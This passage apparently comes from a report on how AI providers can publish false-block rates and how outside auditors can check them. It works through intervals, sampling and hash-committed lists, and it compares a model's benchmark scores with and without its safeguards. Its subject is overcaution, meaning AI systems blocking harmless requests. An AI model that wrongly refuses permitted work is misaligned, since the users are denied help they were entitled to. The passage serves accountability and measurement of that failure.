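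A single average false-block rate is misleading, which is a reason to publish rates by group as well. However, results for small groups are imprecise and may identify a customer. For example, if a group sent 3,000 requests and had one false block, the 95% interval for its false-block rate would run from 0.0008% to 0.19%. A provider could merge groups until each has, say, at least 20 false blocks, and state that it has done so.

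A provider that publishes first may also look worse than a competitor that publishes nothing. Journalists could easily write a headline about the imaginary provider's 7,440 false blocks, even if a competitor that published nothing had ten times as many. A common reporting rule would remove that disadvantage, which is probably the best argument for making disclosure compulsory.

### What an auditor can verify without user data

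An outside auditor can first check that the counts add up and that the interval follows from them. They can also send a fixed set of harmless requests from ordinary accounts and compare the results with the published rate for each subject. In the invented report, 0.55% of biology requests are falsely blocked, so 2,000 typical biology requests should produce about 11 false blocks. If 60 were blocked, either the published rate or the choice of requests would need an explanation.

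Customers can also check the provider's counts against their own logs. The API marks both requests and refusals, so a developer can count them without revealing any text. If ten companies together recorded 300,000 requests and 150 refusals, the provider's records for those accounts should show the same totals.

The auditor can also make it difficult for a provider to choose a flattering sample:

1. The provider lists the identifiers of all blocked requests and publishes a hash of the list, which would no longer match if anyone changed an entry.
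2. The auditor then draws the audit sample, using random numbers that the provider could not have known in advance.
3. The provider's reviewers label the sampled requests, mixed with test cases that the auditor wrote.
4. The auditor calculates the reviewers' accuracy on the test cases and applies the correction.

The auditor can check that the list is complete by sending requests beforehand from accounts the provider cannot recognise as the auditor's, then looking for any resulting blocks on the list. If the provider left out 5% of all blocks at random, the chance that 60 of the auditor's blocks would all appear on the list is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%.

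Where a provider offers the same model with and without its main restrictions, an auditor can compare the two. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of coding tasks, Anthropic reports 55.8% for Fable 5.1 and 60.9% for Mythos 5.1, which is the same model with looser safeguards. If the safeguards caused the whole difference, they intervened on at least 5.1% of the tasks. The true share could be higher, since a fallback model finished the interrupted tasks and may have solved some of them. An auditor cannot tell from this comparison how many interventions were false, because some of the tasks may involve work that Anthropic intends to restrict.

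The labels on real conversations are the part an auditor cannot verify from outside. Reviewers who do well on test cases may still misjudge unusual requests, and a provider could label its own blocks in its favor. To check for this, an independent person has to read at least a few of the requests, either on the provider's premises under a confidentiality agreement or with the users' consent. If that person reads 100 randomly chosen blocks and agrees with every label, they can conclude by the rule of three that they would disagree with fewer than about 3% of the rest.
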